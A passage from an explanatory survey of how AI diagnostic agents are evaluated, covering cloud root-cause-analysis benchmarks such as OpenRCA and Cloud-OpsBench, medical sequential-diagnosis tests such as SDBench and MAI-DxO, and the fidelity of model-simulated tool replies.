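| Qwen3.5-27B, OnlineBoutique | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TrainTicket | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The guidance helped in eight of the 12 comparisons and hurt in four. Worked examples lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on TrainTicket by eight points, and written procedures lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on OnlineBoutique by seven. Wang and colleagues point out that different faults can produce the same symptoms. A successful investigation of one fault can therefore omit checks that another requires. These results are only indirect evidence about tools, because the researchers supplied the guidance, whereas an agent can decide not to call a tool.

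*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by varying an agent's tools over the same 375 recorded failures. The retrieval tools return measurements such as processor use, the analysis tools look for unusual patterns in these measurements, and the diagnosis tools return a ranked list of likely causes. The results below are for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest model tested.

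| Tools available | Right service | Right fault type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 52.7% | 24.3% |
| Analysis | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| Retrieval and analysis | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| Diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% |
| Retrieval and diagnosis | 83.6% | 47.6% |
| Analysis and diagnosis | 78.2% | 48.6% |
| All three | 78.0% | 49.0% |

For fault type, every added group of tools raised the score, so a restricted score was a lower bound. This did not hold for finding the faulty service, where an agent with only the diagnosis tools did better than one that also had the analysis tools.

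Luo and colleagues traced the loss to the agent's final decision. On the same case, the diagnosis tools nearly always returned the same top candidate whether or not the agent also had analysis tools. With diagnosis tools alone, the agent abandoned a correct candidate in 4.2% of runs and replaced a wrong one with the right answer in 2.7%. These figures rose to 9.3% and 3.8% when it also had analysis tools. The extra analysis drew attention to other services with unusual measurements, and the agent sometimes blamed one of them instead.

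Adding tools can make an agent less accurate even when it hardly uses them. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-8B, found the right service in 59.6% of cases with retrieval and analysis tools, but in 45.7% after the researchers added the diagnosis tools. It called the new tools in 0.8% of runs. Its runs became longer and contained more malformed requests, which suggests that the longer list of tools disrupted its search. The other three models improved with the same tools.

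Studies outside diagnosis have found similar effects. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without help. Making one unnecessary tool available cut the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. One model's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that search, find nothing and reply that they have insufficient information, even when they could have answered correctly from memory. Something similar may have contributed to ReAct's 39 refusals. Chain of thought, which read more past incidents and had no tools to choose from, declined only 19 times.

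Faulty results from tools are another risk. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted output from three kinds of tools. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. The false results often replaced answers that the models had got right without tools. A diagnostic service that returns old or incomplete data could mislead an agent in the same way.

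There are also clear examples of tools helping. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) tested agents on 1,500 historical alarms. Tools that gave the same result every time reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), an agent solved 9 of 25 monitoring tasks with a tool for reading logs and 6 without any such tools. It solved 8 when it had a chat service and a project tracker as well as the log tool. These counts are too small to settle much, but they are consistent with logs helping more than discussions about the system.

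That idea also limits how far Luo and colleagues' results apply to Roy and colleagues' agent. Luo and colleagues' tools all worked on the same measurements, so the analysis tools gave the agent another view of data it could already use. A team's logs would give Roy and colleagues' agent evidence it lacked. In the missing-blob incident, reasoning about the report could not replace the log. I therefore expect specialised tools to fix more of these cases than they spoil, at least with a capable model. This is a judgement about the incidents that the restricted test cannot confirm.

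### How far the full-tool score could be from 35%

Even if the lower bound holds, it doesn't rule out most of the possible accuracies. ReAct declined to answer in 39 of the 97 labelled cases. If specialised tools affected only those cases, accuracy could be anywhere from 34/97 (35%), if the tools resolved none of them, to 73/97 (75%), if they resolved all of them. Roy and colleagues don't report this range, which is calculated here from their counts.

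The range depends on the assumption that tools would change nothing else. Without that assumption, the reasoning used for the worst-case bounds for uncovered calls gives a much wider range.

| Assumption about the specialised tools | Possible accuracy on the 97 cases |
|---|---|
| They affect only the 39 refusals | 35% to 75% |
| They never turn a right answer into a wrong one | 35% to 100% |
| No assumption | 0% to 100% |

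The refusals probably had different causes. In some, the agent may have needed a log it could not open, and a tool for reading logs would help. In others, it may have searched past incidents poorly or stopped too early, and a log tool might make no difference. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because many apparent gains from tools on general reasoning tasks came on questions the model could already answer without them.

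A paired test would replace these assumptions with counts. An evaluator would run the same agent on the same incidents with and without the specialised tools, and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong when the tools were added. That requires an environment with the specialised data, which Roy and colleagues did not have.

### Simple tools as a way to study reasoning

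Restricting an agent's tools can also make its failures easier to explain. When an agent with many tools fails, it can be hard to tell whether it reasoned badly, wrote a faulty query or misread a huge file. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) removed most of these complications. A program first turned raw data into short alerts, which the agent received at the start. The agent's tools could only look up a component and its alerts, or show how components were connected. It could not write code or database queries.

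The study ran six openly available models on 300 recorded failures from two systems, varying the method, the format of the input and the types of alerts, for a total of 48,000 runs. In the single-pass method, the model received all the alerts and the full map of the system and answered without tools. The ReAct agent and a second agent, which wrote a plan before acting, had to explore the map through tool calls. The tools therefore gave the agents no evidence beyond what the single-pass model already had.

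Running the models as agents instead of in a single pass did little to improve accuracy. On the easier system, the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included the right component and fault type among its three guesses in 36% of cases in a single pass, 35% as a ReAct agent and 30% as a planning agent. On the harder system, the figures were 7%, 9% and 6%. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2, included the right component in 31% of cases in a single pass, about the same as guessing, but in only 5% as a planning agent. Most of its planning runs ended in errors such as exceeding the step limit.

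Exploration did help some models describe how a fault could have spread. On the easier system, Llama 3.3 included a valid path among its three guesses in 61% of cases with a single pass, 73% with ReAct and 78% with planning. A path counts as valid if its connections exist on the map, even if the fault did not follow it.

More evidence could also make the models worse. When Riddell and colleagues withheld alerts about calls between services, accuracy often rose, by up to about 7 points for the combined diagnosis. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to focus on them and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. But withholding alerts about measurements typically reduced accuracy in finding the component by 7 to 15 points.

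To study the reasoning itself, the researchers drew up a list of 16 failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Two researchers checked 30 of its reports and found very close agreement. The chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points lower when any one of four failures was present: fixing on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, or keeping a belief after contrary evidence. These failures may not have caused the wrong answers, because a difficult case could produce both. A few other failures appeared more often in successful runs. The task required three guesses, so a model could give the right answer first and then invent weak reasons for the other two.

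Newer models benefit more from being able to investigate. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 on 90 recorded failures. The models diagnosed failures in a single call, using evidence that a program had selected, and also as agents that could query the raw data through either a database tool or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent was more accurate in all ten comparisons with a single call to the same model. The mid-tier models averaged 65.3% accuracy with a single call, 72.8% with the database tool and 77.2% with Codex.

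Yet five published diagnostic agents, which also had access to the data, averaged 16% to 53% when run on those models. Their programs fixed some or all of the investigation in advance. In one case, an inventory service had stopped receiving requests, and the log of a shopping-cart service recorded the refused connections. One published agent followed a general procedure that never read logs, and it blamed the cart service. In the single call, the model had those log lines in its package and named the inventory service. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild some of the published agents from their descriptions. They also withheld a fault label that the agent in this example normally uses to choose its procedure, so the comparison may understate how well it works in its intended setting. Even so, a model's score without tools is not a safe lower bound for all agents built around it.

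## Tests on recorded telemetry and stored tool responses

Written incident reports omit most of the evidence, but an evaluator can record it while a system is failing. The evaluator can save the raw data for the agent to search, or run the diagnostic tools in advance and save their responses. Either way, every agent investigates the same failure, and the evaluator can repeat the test long after the system has recovered.

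### OpenRCA, an archive to search

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 335 failures from a telecom database system, a bank and an online market. Its archive holds 68.5 GB of telemetry, the data that running software records about itself. This includes metrics, which are regular measurements such as processor use; logs, which are text messages from individual programs; and traces, which show how a request passed from one service to the next.

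The agent receives a question about a half-hour window in which something failed. A full diagnosis consists of the component where the fault began, the start time and the reason, but a question may require only one or two of these. The prompt lists every permitted component and reason, and a start time counts as correct if it is within a minute of the recorded one. The agent scores 1 if every requested element is correct and 0 otherwise.

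In one case from the bank, the agent only had to name the faulty component. It found unusual metrics in several places, followed the traces to a server called Tomcat01 and read that server's logs. It concluded that Tomcat01 was losing network packets. The recorded reason was slow network traffic, but the answer still scored 1 because it named the right server.

Each system has about 20 GB of data, far more than a model can read, so Xu and colleagues built RCA-agent, which has a controller and an executor. The controller decides what to examine, and the executor writes Python code, runs it on the files and reports the results. Because the code can apply any filter, time window or calculation, the agent can get an answer to any query about the data in the archive.

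The failures come from an annual competition in automated operations. Xu and colleagues began with 1,753 records from the three systems and cut the larger sets to leave 412. Three experienced engineers then checked whether the telemetry revealed the recorded cause. This step removed 77 records whose data were missing, showed no cause or supported a different one. The benchmark therefore contains only failures that engineers thought an investigator could diagnose from the archive, so its scores can't show how often the evidence is missing in real work. Xu and colleagues call these real-world failures, but Bi and colleagues, who reused some of them, say the faults in all their source datasets were deliberately injected.

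### Twelve ways to fail

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. No method solved a question that required all three elements.

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on all 335 cases with five newer models, 1,675 runs in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.5% of the cases fully correct, GPT-5 mini 8.4%, GPT-OSS 120B 6.9%, Solar Pro 2 5.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 3.9%. A coding agent then searched the runs for recurring mistakes, and the researchers checked its classifications. They identified 12 types of failure, seven of which concern the reasoning or code of a single role.

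| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misreading what the data mean | 71.2% |
| Skipping a relevant component or metric | 63.9% |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Writing faulty code | 27.2% |
| Using only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |
| Examining the wrong time window | 23.3% |
| Not checking a finding against other data | 18.6% |

Three more types of failure arise between the controller and the executor, for example when the code doesn't follow the controller's instructions. The last two are running out of memory and running out of steps. Kim and colleagues counted failures in all runs, including the few correct ones, so the table doesn't show which failures led to wrong answers.

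The two most common failures appeared in more than half of the runs with every model. Kim and colleagues conclude that the shared agent design is the main bottleneck. As evidence, they report that better prompts did not meaningfully improve results on 70 bank cases. Letting the two roles see each other's code and output, however, reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

However, all five models shared one design, so their results don't distinguish the effect of the design from the difficulty of the data or the limits of that generation of models. Later results suggest that the model matters a good deal. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran the original agent with GPT-5.2. Their scores for the separate systems add up to 74 of 335 cases, or 22%, well above the best result from Kim and colleagues.

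The effect of the agent's design is less consistent. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared RCA-agent with general coding agents on the most recent fifth of the cases. Replacing RCA-agent with Codex raised the score from 32% to 45% with GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 46% with GLM-5.2, but lowered it from 28% to 20% with DeepSeek-V4.

### Faulty reasoning or missing evidence

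When an agent fails on recorded data, the archive may or may not have contained the evidence it needed. Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish these two cases. In their own system, a program first flags unusual measurements in the half-hour window. GPT-5.2 then reasons about them and can consult logs and traces.

They ran this system on 70 cases from one of the two copies of the online market. They then gave a second agent the correct answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading there. They classified the mistake as a reasoning gap if the agent found such a chain, and as data ambiguity if it didn't.

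| Element | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, 120 of the 130 mistakes were reasoning gaps. In one case, the shipping service read 2,410 MB from disk in a single measurement. The agent noticed these "very large" reads but dismissed them because they began later than trouble elsewhere, and blamed the checkout service, whose reads were about 155 times smaller.

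The second agent already knew the answers, though. Someone who knows the answer can often find evidence for it, even if that evidence would not have singled it out beforehand. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. Two practising engineers reviewed a sample of the classifications and largely agreed with them, but they had seen the answers too. Xu and colleagues had also removed the failures that their engineers could not diagnose.

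Bi and colleagues found missing evidence more often in a broader check. They screened 542 cases from eight datasets, including OpenRCA, and excluded 56 (about 10%) because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find signs of the fault in the telemetry. The datasets' creators had meant these cases to be solvable.

Gopal and Krishnan also tested what would help the agent reason better, using 78 cases from the other copy of the market. Their system had followed a fixed five-step procedure and solved 11 cases. Without the procedure, it solved 22. Adding rules about how each fault appears in the data raised the total to 28 with the procedure and 33 without it. They had derived these rules from the first copy's failures and correct answers. Rules that a model wrote from just the names of the faults and metrics brought the total to only 15. After correction for multiple comparisons,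 the gain from the derived rules remained statistically significant, but the gain from dropping the procedure did not.

Part of the drop in score under the procedure may come from how the competition's organisers injected the faults. The procedure favoured the earliest anomaly as the cause. But in the first copy of the market, the median gap between faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the half-hour window, so a window could open with the after-effects of the previous fault. Favouring the earliest anomaly can therefore lose an agent points here, though it would do less harm in a service that fails once a month.

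### The best scores so far

OpenRCA scores have risen quickly, although the highest ones come from a smaller test set.

| Agent and model | Test cases | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| RCA-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 335 | 11.3% |
| RCA-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 335 | 12.5% |
| RCA-agent, GPT-5.2 | All 335 | 22.1% |
| RCAFlow, DeepSeek-V3 | All 335 | 41.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Most recent fifth | 44.9% |
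| Codex, GLM-5.2 | Most recent fifth | 46.1% |
| OpsHarness, GPT-5.5 | Most recent fifth | 58.0% |

RCAFlow turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. Its overall score here combines the scores that Gopal and Krishnan quote for the three systems. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness around general coding agents. It diagnoses the earlier four-fifths of the cases, learns the correct answers and saves lessons for later. This resembles an engineer gaining experience with one company's systems, but it makes 58.0% a poor comparison for agents that see each system for the first time. The last three rows weight the three systems equally, although the telecom system contributes only about 11 test cases, so one more correct answer there raises the telecom score by about nine points.

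An agent's average score can conceal large differences between the systems it diagnoses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, RCA-agent and Claude Code had similar averages (26.4% and 25.9%), but RCA-agent solved 54% of the bank cases and 9% of the telecom cases, while Claude Code solved 24% and 36%. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) raise this problem in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, after auditing OpenRCA and two other benchmark families. Engineers at a bank and at a telecom company could reasonably choose different agents based on the same results.

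The newest models do far better on an easier form of the task, in which the agent has to name the right component but not the time or the reason. Codex did this in 87% of Bi and colleagues' 90 screened cases, both with GPT-6.1 Sol and with GPT-6 Astra. Only 14 of the cases came from OpenRCA, but the result still suggests that the OpenRCA scores above understate what current models could do.

### How Cloud-OpsBench saves tool responses

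An agent searching an archive works with files, whereas an on-call engineer mostly uses tools that query a running system. Wang and colleagues give the example of a failed payment in TrainTicket, a demonstration application. A model with an archive can search all the logs for a database error, but an engineer would have to look up the payment service's dependencies, pick the order service and request its logs. Wang and colleagues built Cloud-OpsBench to test how agents make these choices without keeping a live system running for each agent.

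Both applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Wang and colleagues collected possible faults from Kubernetes documentation, developers' forums and research papers. A language model turned each fault into a template, which experienced reviewers checked. The final set has 57 types of fault, including failed database logins, full storage quotas, slow networks and bugs in the application's code.

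To create a case, a program restores the cluster to a clean state, confirms that it works and introduces a fault. In one case, Kubernetes was configured to send requests only to copies of the currency service with the label "production", but no copy had that label, so requests could not reach the service.

A second program then verifies that the fault is active and has caused the expected symptoms, because Kubernetes repairs some problems by itself. For instance, if someone bars a program from one machine, Kubernetes may start it on another. If verification fails, the system revises the plan up to three times before abandoning it. Of 800 plans, 754 led to usable cases.

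Wang and colleagues then record the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. The tools can list and describe objects in the cluster, read settings and source code, show how services depend on each other, fetch logs and alerts, test connections and check the machines. For each case, a program works out the valid arguments from the services, machines and files that exist, runs the tools with them and saves every reply. A case averages 599 replies and 3.5 MB for OnlineBoutique, and 1,708 replies and 8.8 MB for TrainTicket. The recordings are small because the tools return summaries, such as alerts, instead of raw measurements.

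During the test, the agent receives the list of tools, the permitted answers and a description of the symptoms. It chooses which tool calls to make, and a program returns the saved replies. In the currency case, the agent might first see that the service has no working addresses, then compare the labels in the service's settings with those on the running copies.

When a request has no saved reply, the agent gets an error or an empty result. This is sometimes realistic, since a real cluster would also reject a misspelt service name. The published accuracy tables do not give the number of sensible requests that the recording doesn't cover, so readers cannot work out a worst-case range for the scores.

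### Eleven models and the hard TrainTicket cases

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models with the same ReAct agent and a limit of 20 steps. The scores below are for joint accuracy, which requires both the right component and the right type of fault. The hard cases are slowdowns and code defects, which the researchers labelled hard before testing any agent.

| Model | OnlineBoutique, all | OnlineBoutique, hard | TrainTicket, all | TrainTicket, hard |
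|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
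| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

These scores are not an upper limit, because stronger models now exist, including the two GPT-6 models that Bi and colleagues tested. Changing the agent program can also raise scores. With a limit of 50 tool calls, GLM-5.1 scored 0.81 on OnlineBoutique and 0.55 on TrainTicket as a ReAct agent, but 0.86 and 0.67 in Codex.

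On OnlineBoutique, every model was better at finding the faulty component than at identifying the type of fault. GPT-5 found the component in 86% of cases and the type in 69%, because a broken service is often easy to spot and several faults could explain its behaviour. On TrainTicket, agents sometimes identified the type of fault but not the component. Many of its services share a database, and agents blamed the service that reported a database error when the fault was in the database.

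GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy TrainTicket cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. Five other models also scored zero on the hard cases, in which a fault-injection tool had overloaded a processor or disrupted the network. The programs could still look healthy while the slowdown spread through the 41-service application.

Poor reasoning may not fully explain these zeros. The agents saw alerts that a program had generated when a measurement crossed a threshold, but they couldn't compare the raw measurements, which agents can do in OpenRCA. Wang and colleagues checked that each recording contained the evidence they considered necessary, but the people who defined that evidence knew the fault. As in Gopal and Krishnan's audit, evidence that looks sufficient in hindsight may not distinguish the true cause from other possible causes. Consistent with this, Qwen3-235B-A22B collected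 all the required evidence in 43% of the hard TrainTicket cases but gave the right diagnosis in only 6%. Giving agents the raw measurements for the same cases would show how much working from alerts had lowered their scores.

### What a recording cannot answer

An agent tested on recorded data cannot find evidence that nobody recorded. OpenRCA's telecom data include no logs, so an agent cannot check error messages there. Cloud-OpsBench keeps logs and measurements only from the period between the last health check and the verification of the fault, and therefore excludes faults that require a long history or later observations. An engineer could not tell from such a recording whether today's traffic is unusual for a Monday.

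Neither benchmark records what happens after an action that changes the system, such as restarting a service or undoing a software update. Cloud-OpsBench can store the result of a connection test because the test doesn't change the application.

The two designs differ most in what they let an agent do with the data. In OpenRCA, the agent can devise a new analysis and run it on the files, but it doesn't have to operate the tools an engineer would use. In Cloud-OpsBench, the agent has to choose among such tools, but the log tools take only the name of a service and its group, so it never needs to write a search query. Roy and colleagues identified specialised query languages as one of the main difficulties of real diagnosis. Both benchmarks also give the agent a list of possible answers, which on-call engineers don't have.

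If the 12 tools are too few, Wang and colleagues can inject the same fault again, run a new tool and add its responses. A company that recorded a real incident usually can't do this, because its engineers have already fixed the system.

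## Tests in which a language model writes the missing results

When a recording has no answer to a tool call, an evaluator can have a language model make one up. Suppose a patient's doctors found the disease with a scan and a biopsy. Another doctor, tested on the case later, might reasonably start with a blood test the patient never had, so the record has no result for it. A language model that has the whole record can write a result that fits the rest of the case.

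### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a test of this kind that they built at Microsoft. SDBench makes interactive investigations from 304 case reports that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects such cases because they are difficult and instructive.

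The investigator, either a physician or an AI system, starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs had not relieved her symptoms. The investigator can then ask questions in ordinary language, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, answers the requests. It has the full case report, including the diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules, which allow it to release only what a clinician could learn from that particular question or test. It refuses vague requests, so an investigator has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results, and the investigator must order the exact test for a finding that proves a particular disease before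 it will reveal that finding.

A second model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the diagnosis has the right core disease but lacks some detail, and treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

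SDBench also keeps a running total of costs. A visit costs $300, covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the investigator orders a test. A program converts each test into US billing codes and looks up the price in one American health system's 2023 list. Investigators that order everything therefore run up high totals. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's own system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and found the cause for $795.

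### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

In early trials, many requests were for details or tests that the published case did not mention, and the Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply discouraged reasonable alternatives and revealed which requests departed from the path the patient's own doctors had taken, so they changed the Gatekeeper to write a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Investigators get no sign that the result is invented.

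A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the replies, some real and some invented. They looked for hints about the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and conclusive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies as possibly problematic but, after discussion, concluded that none of the eight had leaked the diagnosis.

### Physicians and MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 newest cases through a text chat with the Gatekeeper and gave 764 diagnoses in total. On average they spent about 12 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best physician was right 41% of the time. The average cost was $2,963 per case.

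In Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), one language model plays a panel of five physicians. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would tell them apart. The third argues against the leading explanation, the fourth looks for cheaper options, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

| Investigator | Right diagnosis | Average cost per case |
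|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 newest cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of this accuracy came from o3. Without a budget, the panel cut o3's costs by 40% and raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Combining several panels did produce a significant gain. Weaker models benefited more from the panel, which improved accuracy by an average of 11 points across models.

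The AI scores in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians were tested on only 56. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on those 56, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap between it and the physicians. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

The physicians' working conditions may explain part of it. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines or other outside sources, because they could have found the answers to the published cases online. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that this took away the textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues that modern medicine relies on. They also considered 21 generalists too few to support broad conclusions.

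### The October 2026 version

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This version partly addresses the objection about reference materials, since some physicians could now use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

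| Cases | Physicians without references | Physicians with references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | about 22% | 36.1% | 83.2% |

References therefore accounted for about 14 points, and a gap of 47 points remained. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO got its strongest main results with GPT-5 and improved in further tests with GPT-5.5. The researchers said to expect a smaller gap if specialists replaced the generalists. This matters because a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist.

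The new version also has a second set of cases, more typical of daily practice. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes it as 325 records of emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and physicians 46.8%. The gap of 33.5 points was smaller than on the journal cases because the physicians did better.

The 2025 paper acknowledged that none of the journal patients were healthy, so it could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Emergency admissions help only a little, since hospitals mostly admit people who are ill. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

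### Two designs that invent nothing

In a 2024 study that preceded SDBench, Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real hospital records of patients with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models could request a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans. If the hospital had not performed one of these, the program reported that it was unavailable. The models, which are now old, did worse than physicians.

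Every result in such a test is real, but missing results can give hints, as SDBench's original "Not Available" replies did. If a gallbladder scan is available, a doctor probably had a reason to order it. Restricting the test to a few common conditions makes the gaps less serious, because doctors order much the same tests for most patients with those conditions.

Evaluators can also avoid inventing results by not letting the model choose tests. M3 Global Research describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science in April 2026, that included the charts of 76 emergency patients in Boston. OpenAI's o1-preview gave a diagnosis at three fixed moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor saw them, and when the hospital admitted them. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, the model got only the information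 available at each moment, and the researchers had not cleaned up the data.

At the first of these moments, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the better of two attending physicians, a difference of nine patients. This measures how well the model interprets an incomplete record, but not whether it would have ordered the right tests, because the hospital's staff had already chosen them. An equivalent test for cloud incidents would give a model everything the engineers had seen after 5, 20 and 60 minutes. It would need no answers to new queries, but it also wouldn't measure how well the model chooses what to investigate, which is the part of the job that makes diagnostic agents hard to test.

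### Model-written replies from software tools

Researchers who test agents on general software tasks began using invented replies earlier, for a more practical reason. Many of their agents use APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another. Online APIs change, fail or disappear, so the same agent can get a different score a month later.

*StableToolBench* (2024) put a program between the agent and these services. The program first looks for a saved reply. If it has none, it calls the real API, and if that fails, a language model writes a reply using the API's documentation and examples of real calls. The program then saves the reply and returns it to any later agent that makes the same call. This makes comparisons fairer, but if the language model made a mistake, that mistake becomes a permanent part of the test.

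*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) still includes this method as an option. A language model receives a tool's description and the agent's arguments, and writes the tool's output. A separate LLM judge checks, among other things, whether the outputs the agent received support its final answer, but an answer can pass this check and still be false if the outputs were invented.

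How closely such replies match real ones depends on the simulator's design. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a model on pairs of requests and real replies from more than 7,000 APIs. The trained model's replies were closer to the real ones than those of models that were only given instructions, and using it in StableToolBench gave results comparable to those from real APIs.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 real interactions, half successful and half failed. Before each comparison, the researchers restored the situation of the real call so that the simulator would not fail merely because it lacked a user's ID. Their code-based simulator scored about three times as high as a baseline on two measures of text similarity. The baseline produced generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes.

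That is a serious defect for diagnosis. In the missing-blob incident, the exact wording of an error was one of the few clues in the report. An agent that gets "request failed" instead of "Specified blob does not exist" loses that clue, even though both replies correctly indicate an error.

Text similarity does not show how much such differences affect a score. *Gecko* (2026) measured this more directly by having an LLM judge whether agents completed their tasks with real tools and with simulated ones.

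| Tools | Successes the judge recognised | Failures the judge recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simulated | 91.3% | 87.5% |

If p is the true success rate, the judge's average score is 0.967p + 0.125(1 − p) with real tools and 0.913p + 0.125(1 − p) with simulated ones. An agent that truly succeeds in 60% of tasks would score 63% with real tools and 60% with simulated ones. The simulated score is closer to the true rate only because the judge's errors happen to cancel out. Simulated tools lower a strong agent's score more than a weak one's, because the reduction is 5.4 points multiplied by p. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every agent.

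*EnvSimBench* (2026) criticises earlier work for not defining fidelity as something to measure. It tests a simulating model one step at a time and compares each reply with an answer computed by a program. The simulator receives the information it needs about the current state at each step, so an early mistake cannot affect later replies and it is clear which replies are wrong. In a real test, however, the simulator must also stay consistent over a long run, which step-by-step accuracy does not measure.

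Diagnosis is harder to simulate than most software tasks. A simulator can work out the reply to a calendar request from the request and the calendar, but the reply to a log search depends on a fault that the agent has not yet found. Unless the simulator is given the fault, it has to guess. For the missing blob, a model told that a cleanup job was responsible could write a storage log containing the deletion. It would then have to keep the times, names and request counts consistent with every other log and measurement the agent might open.

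### Whether invented results lean towards the answer

The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it writes a result, so a test could be more informative than it would be in a real patient. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and an X-ray shows a certain sign in 80% of patients with A and 20% of those with B. An investigator who chooses A when the sign is present and B when it is absent will be right 80% of the time. If the Gatekeeper always returns the typical result for the true disease, the same investigator will be right every time.

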